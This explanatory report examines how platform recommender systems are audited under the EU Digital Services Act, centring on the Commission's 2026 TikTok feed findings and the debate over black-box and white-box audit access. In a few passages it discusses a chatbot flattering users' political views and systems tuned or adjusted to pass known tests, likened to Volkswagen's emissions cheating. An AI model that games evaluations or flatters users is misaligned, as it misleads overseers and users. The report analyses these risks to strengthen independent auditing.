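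TikTok told Euronews that the findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that it would challenge them by every means available (*TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says*, 2026). The findings were still preliminary in November 2026.

The Commission's evidence against Meta over scam advertisements, in preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, also included little that resembled a code review. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) mentions public outside evidence, "internal responses", Meta's replies to requests for information, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators.

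### How much access does an audit need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that examiners should have two kinds of access beyond a system's outputs. White-box access is full access to the model, including its learned parameters and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

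They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. A limited number of tests can prove that a fault exists, but can't prove that there is none without further assumptions. This applies to feeds as well as chatbots, because nobody can simulate every viewing history.

Outputs do not show which part of a system produced a result. If a harmful video never appears in a test, the recommender may have ranked it low or a separate filter may have removed it. If the filter works only in English, similar videos in other languages could still appear.

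A further premise is that results depend on which tests the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Methods that try to explain an output by changing the input and observing the effect can also misidentify the cause.

Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access helps with all of this. Auditors can use documentation to decide where to look and training data to trace a fault to its source. With white-box methods, they can find failures more efficiently and examine what a model represents internally. The paper's example is a chatbot that might flatter users' political views. If a classifier could not predict from the model's internal numbers whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any set of sample conversations. An examiner could similarly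 test whether a classifier can predict a user's viewing history from the numbers used to rank an unprofiled feed. However, a negative result might only mean that the classifier was too weak.

The last premise is that companies can allow all this without their secrets getting out. Auditors could work through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, under legal duties of confidentiality. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

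Confidential documents in EU cases can still become public. A US House committee published the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) against X, which the Commission had marked for distribution on a need-to-know basis. The committee's copy need not have come from the Commission, since X would have had one too.

The conclusion is that outputs alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. Much of the supporting evidence comes from language and image models, and some of it is barely relevant to feeds. For instance, an examiner would learn little about a video recommender by training it further to bring out hidden abilities. The points about separate components and predictable tests are much more relevant.

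Casper and colleagues also criticise Google for claiming, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code. The claim has some merit for a learned recommender, but that is a reason to give examiners the model and the data as well as the source code.

The main argument for relying on outputs is that many legal duties concern a system's effects, which show up in its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit because it provides evidence of how the system behaves in practice, regardless of its internal workings. Black-box access also carries less risk of exposing secrets. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access. In the TikTok feed case of November 2026, officials said they had not needed the company's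 exact algorithm.

This reply works best for Articles 34 and 35. To learn whether a feed harms teenagers, an examiner would learn more from exposure logs and the platform's own experiments than from its code. However, internal experiments count as outside-the-box evidence in Casper and colleagues' terms, so anyone who relies on them has accepted half of the argument. Article 34 also requires the company to have assessed the risk properly, and examiners need documents to check that it did.

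The case for inside access is stronger for Articles 27 and 38, and for the bans on using sensitive data or minors' profiles to target advertisements, because these rules concern what goes into the algorithm. Outside tests can still detect a breach, but they are a poor way to establish compliance.

### When auditors rely on documents

Access is of little use if the auditor does not test anything with it. Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors had checked the same duties in four of the first independent compliance audits, which covered the period between August 2023 and June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

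| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users choose how the feed works (Article 27(3)) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Protect minors, including from profiled advertising (Article 28) | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no method or figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty because a Commission case was under way |
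| Do not target advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data (Article 26(3)) | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked prohibited keywords |

Several of these checks do not establish what they were meant to. A menu can offer a choice that barely affects the feed, and a contract does not show what data an advertiser used. A system that blocks the word "diabetes" can still identify people with diabetes from what they watch. Even the YouTube comparison, the most direct test of the feed options, did not include a measure of how much the recommendations had changed.

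The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical, although the two services have different users and are used differently. Solarova and colleagues also found that KPMG, TikTok's auditor, gave negative conclusions where it admitted it lacked evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG may simply have been the most candid auditor, but a reader comparing the reports could easily conclude that TikTok was the worst of the four platforms.

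The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. The four reports also come from the first year of a new system. The reports are reasonable evidence that the published audits did not justify their conclusions, but weaker evidence that the auditors did no serious technical work.

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users, but their example could wrongly fail platforms that do not profile minors. They would give teenage and adult accounts the same interests and count the advertisements that match those interests. If the teenagers did not see significantly fewer, they would conclude that the platform was profiling minors. A platform that profiled nobody would fail this test, because both groups would see about the same number. A platform that profiled only adults could also fail if the study was too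 small to detect the difference. It would be better to compare teenage accounts that have different interests and see whether their advertisements differ by more than chance.

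## Checking and reproducing findings, with the TikTok feed case of 2026

Even a well-designed comparison of teenage accounts could give a different result if repeated a week later. An examiner can check the result in three ways. Repeating the test with the same set-up shows how much the result varies. Reproducing the analysis means having someone else check whether the original recordings and code lead to the same numbers. Replicating the study means collecting new data, with new accounts and perhaps a different method, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

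These checks catch different mistakes. If a script counts some videos twice, repeating the test with that script will give the same wrong answer, but a person reproducing the analysis could find the error. If all the test accounts ran on an old phone that the platform treats unusually, reproducing the analysis would give the same result, and only a replication on other phones would reveal the problem.

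### Why a live platform is hard to test twice

The algorithm and the videos both keep changing. An examiner might run test accounts that linger on body-image videos and find that these videos fill 30% of their feeds in November and 40% in January. The company may have retrained its model, or people may have uploaded more diet videos after Christmas. It helps to also run accounts that don't linger on these videos both times. If the share in their feeds rose from 6% to 16%, the difference between the two groups is still 24 percentage points, so lingering has about the same effect as before.

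Researchers should not expect a second study to find the same videos, because feeds are personal. Even Boeker and Urman's idle twin accounts had only about a third of their posts in common. Researchers should instead compare the share of videos on a theme, or the size of an effect, and decide beforehand how close the two results have to be. An examiner also cannot go back to an old feed, because scrolling through it changes the account's history, so the recording is the only evidence of what the feed showed.

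Platforms also put users into experimental groups without telling them. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report on a confidential company document about one such experiment. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but it kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. TikTok ran the test for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness". *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes the group as about 10% of the platform's entire user base, but 15 million people would be a much smaller share of TikTok's worldwide audience.

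This evidence concerns American users several years ago and does not show that TikTok ran a similar test on EU accounts in 2026. If it did, test accounts would presumably be assigned to groups like any others. That could badly distort a small study, and two careful teams could publish quite different figures on the same day. Suppose troubling videos fill 10% of the feed on the safer version and 40% on the old one. An examiner with 20 randomly assigned accounts would expect two to get the old version. But there is about a one in eight chance that none would, giving an average of 10%, and a similar chance that four or more would, giving 16% or higher.

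Matched pairs do not fully solve this, because in 18% of pairs only one of the two accounts would be on the old version. Academics can use more accounts and check whether the feeds fall into distinct groups. The Commission could ask TikTok which group each account was in, but that would reveal which accounts were tests unless the request hid them among thousands of ordinary accounts.

### What an audit has to keep

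An examiner who wants others to be able to check a finding needs to keep at least these records:

| Record | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Account histories, including the declared age and every like, pause and button press | Confirm that the accounts differed only in the intended way |
| Timestamps | Match a change in the feed to a news event, an update or the examiner's own actions |
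| App version, phone model and operating system | Separate the effect of a software update from the effect of the treatment |
| Raw captures, such as screen recordings and the data the app received | Recount the videos and find any that the analysis left out |
| Labelling rules and each labeller's separate answers | Label a sample again and measure disagreement |
| Code for running the accounts and analysing the results | Rerun the analysis and look for errors |

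The archive should hold the raw captures and not just a list of links, because creators delete videos and a checker cannot relabel a deleted video. It should also include failed runs. If an examiner ran 40 accounts and reported only the 20 with the most alarming feeds, a checker would need the records of the other 20 to notice.

### The findings on the "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's main feed breached the DSA by leading users into "rabbit holes". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission thinks this can be harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It faulted TikTok's assessment of the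 risk and its efforts to reduce it.

The most detailed account of the investigation comes from a press briefing reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026). Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, examined about 20,000 videos, and brought in psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists. Neither this account nor the Commission's summary mentions ECAT, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff took part.

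The investigators chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. The officials argued that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. This choice makes harm harder to prove, but it keeps attention on the recommender system, because TikTok cannot solve the problem by removing prohibited videos faster.

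The Commission judged three of TikTok's safeguards inadequate. The company's "dispersion" techniques, meant to diversify the feed, were ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, reports the Commission's explanation that the button stops working because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

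The Commission therefore wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on preferences that users state. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026).

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The parts of TikTok's response that Chan quotes contain no figures and do not identify a specific error.

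One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the findings about what the feed showed and whether the controls worked. Outsiders would find it harder to predict what would happen if TikTok stopped using viewing time as a signal, because other signals may overlap with it. TikTok could find out with a randomised experiment.

### What the public evidence supports

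The figure of 20,000 videos is hard to interpret without the number of accounts or users behind it. The document that Bloomberg obtained also reviewed the viewing history of a 16-year-old in the control group who died by suicide in February 2022. He had seen 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, according to Stanciuc. At that rate, one person would watch 20,000 in just over five weeks. The same total could come from 100 accounts that watched 200 videos each, which would support a much broader conclusion. Public reports don't give the number of accounts or users, or how many of the videos came from test accounts and how many from TikTok's data on real users.

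Each finding about a safeguard also needs its own baseline. Ideally, an examiner would measure the effect of dispersion by comparing the normal feed with one where dispersion is switched off. TikTok can make that comparison, as its American experiment shows, but outsiders cannot. According to the press release, the diversification measures "do not sufficiently reduce" how often similar content appears. That wording allows for some reduction, but the Commission has not published how large it is or explained how much would be enough.

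The obvious baseline for testing the "not interested" button is a matching account that never presses it, but that comparison may not settle the argument. If a test account presses the button on diet videos but keeps watching them to the end, and more diet videos arrive, the Commission can say that viewing time has overridden the user's choice, while TikTok can say that the user evidently still wanted to watch. A third group of accounts should therefore press the button and then skip every diet video. If diet videos kept coming to those accounts, TikTok's explanation would fail.

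Likes are ambiguous too. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people sometimes like a video to draw more attention to its subject, or save it to examine critically later. A simulated user has no such motives. An auditor who treats every scripted like as a sign of interest makes the same assumption that the Commission criticises in TikTok's algorithm.

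It is also unclear who labelled the videos. The psychologists and psychiatrists may have done it themselves, written rules for other people to apply or only reviewed the results. This matters because one person may see a recipe where another sees diet advice. Say two experts each label 200 of 1,000 videos as body-image content, and they give the same answer for 900 videos. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 680. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

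(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

Many researchers would accept that score, even though each expert would have rejected a quarter of the videos the other labelled as body-image content. The Commission has not published an agreement score, so nobody outside the case can tell how much its results depend on who did the labelling.

The link to harm rests partly on expert judgement. An official said that a chain of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos has a negative effect on mental well-being. The Brussels Times listed possible effects including anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders. Psychiatrists are well placed to say which videos could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but the Commission has not announced any study of what happened to the people who watched them. It may not need one, because the DSA's duties concern risks, which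 can be serious before anyone has proved harm to a particular user.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that the Commission's findings closely echo two Amnesty International studies, in which children who engaged with mental health videos could end up with feeds full of depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer writes from Amnesty's side, so the comparison is not neutral. The studies are useful evidence that rabbit holes exist on TikTok, but they do not replicate the Commission's work. The investigators left out content that broke TikTok's rules, and Amnesty's studies do not test the Commission's claims about how long a refresh lasts or when the "not interested" button stops working.

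### What TikTok measured

TikTok had already accepted part of the Commission's argument. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's risk assessment report for 2025, in which TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated videos on a theme. TikTok acknowledges there that watching them may harm well-being even when each video complies with the rules. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about whether repetition can be harmful than about how often it happens and how well the safeguards work.

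Isola's main criticism is that TikTok's report does not measure this. The company rated the remaining risk as "Medium", partly on the basis of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so removal figures cannot show whether someone is still getting a fifth video in a row about the same subject. The report also counts how many people use the tools that users control, but does not measure what happens to their feeds afterwards.

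The report also does not state how much repetition the dispersion system allows. It gives one set of ratings to a broad category that includes rabbit holes, excessive use and social comparison, so readers cannot tell how serious TikTok considers rabbit holes in particular. TikTok may have left better measurements out of the public version, but if so, it missed a good opportunity to use them in its defence.

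A good measure of repeated exposure would include both the length of runs of similar videos and their total number over days or weeks. If 50 of the 200 videos in a feed are about dieting, the system could put one in every fourth position. A measure of consecutive videos would then show no repetition, even though the user had watched 50 videos about dieting. A good measure would also report the most exposed users separately, because an average across all users could hide a small group with very concentrated feeds.

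### Should the tests stay secret?

Officials told reporters that they had spent two and a half years developing investigatory infrastructure that they called "amongst the world's most advanced". They said they had to keep the specific tests secret so that platforms could not game them.

It is reasonable to worry that a platform could detect the Commission's tests and cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Similarly, if a platform learned that the Commission's test accounts always watched diet videos for exactly 12 seconds, it could give a milder feed to any account that did the same. Independent researchers helped expose Volkswagen's deception by measuring emissions on the road, which shows the value of outside checks.

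When the methods are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the test accounts behaved like real people or whether the investigators discarded inconvenient results. They also cannot reliably judge TikTok's claim that the findings are inaccurate. This matters more because the Commission is also bringing the case.

Publishing the accounts' names, devices or scripts would help a platform detect the accounts, but it is hard to see how TikTok could exploit the number of accounts, the rate of agreement between labellers or the average effect of pressing "not interested". The Commission could release those figures and keep the rest confidential.

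TikTok can examine the documents in the Commission's file and reply in writing, but Article 79 of the DSA excludes the Commission's internal documents, which might include some of the testing code. TikTok is well placed to check the findings because it can compare the evidence with its own logs. It has a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but not to point out those in its favour, such as test accounts that saw less troubling content than real teenagers do. The public may never see its objections in full.

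If the file reveals the test methods, TikTok will have learned them while independent researchers have not. Keeping them secret would then mainly protect investigations of other companies, which is still a legitimate purpose. The officials said they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok", and according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, the Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024.

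As a compromise, the Commission could publish its methods after it has closed the case and stopped using the accounts. In the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code calculated from the files. The hash would reveal nothing about the tests, but because any change to the files would produce a different code, it would later prove that the records were the originals. After publication of the methods, other researchers could reproduce the analysis, but the feed would probably have changed too much for them to repeat the tests. The Commission would also have to protect the people who appear in the videos, many of whom may be minors.

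Confidential review would be quicker. Independent experts could rerun the code, inspect the discarded accounts and relabel a random sample of the videos. If they relabelled 500 videos and disagreed with 10% of the original labels, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. They could publish their conclusions without describing the tests. People would have to trust the reviewers, so it would be better if the Commission were not the only body choosing them.

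Vetted researchers could test the conclusion without knowing the Commission's methods. They could request anonymised records of what a random sample of EU users saw and count how often the feeds concentrated on one troubling theme. This would be the most convincing check because it would use different data and cover real users, but it is also the least available, since no coordinator had approved an application for non-public data by mid-September 2026.

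The regular tests that the Commission wants TikTok to run could also help. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the press release gives no details of these tests, and suggests an independent audit with transparently documented results. If TikTok had to publish the same measure of repeated exposure every year, outsiders could follow it over time and compare it with their own data. But TikTok could learn to do well on a fixed measure, for instance by spacing out the diet videos, so the Commission would still need to run some unannounced tests of its own.
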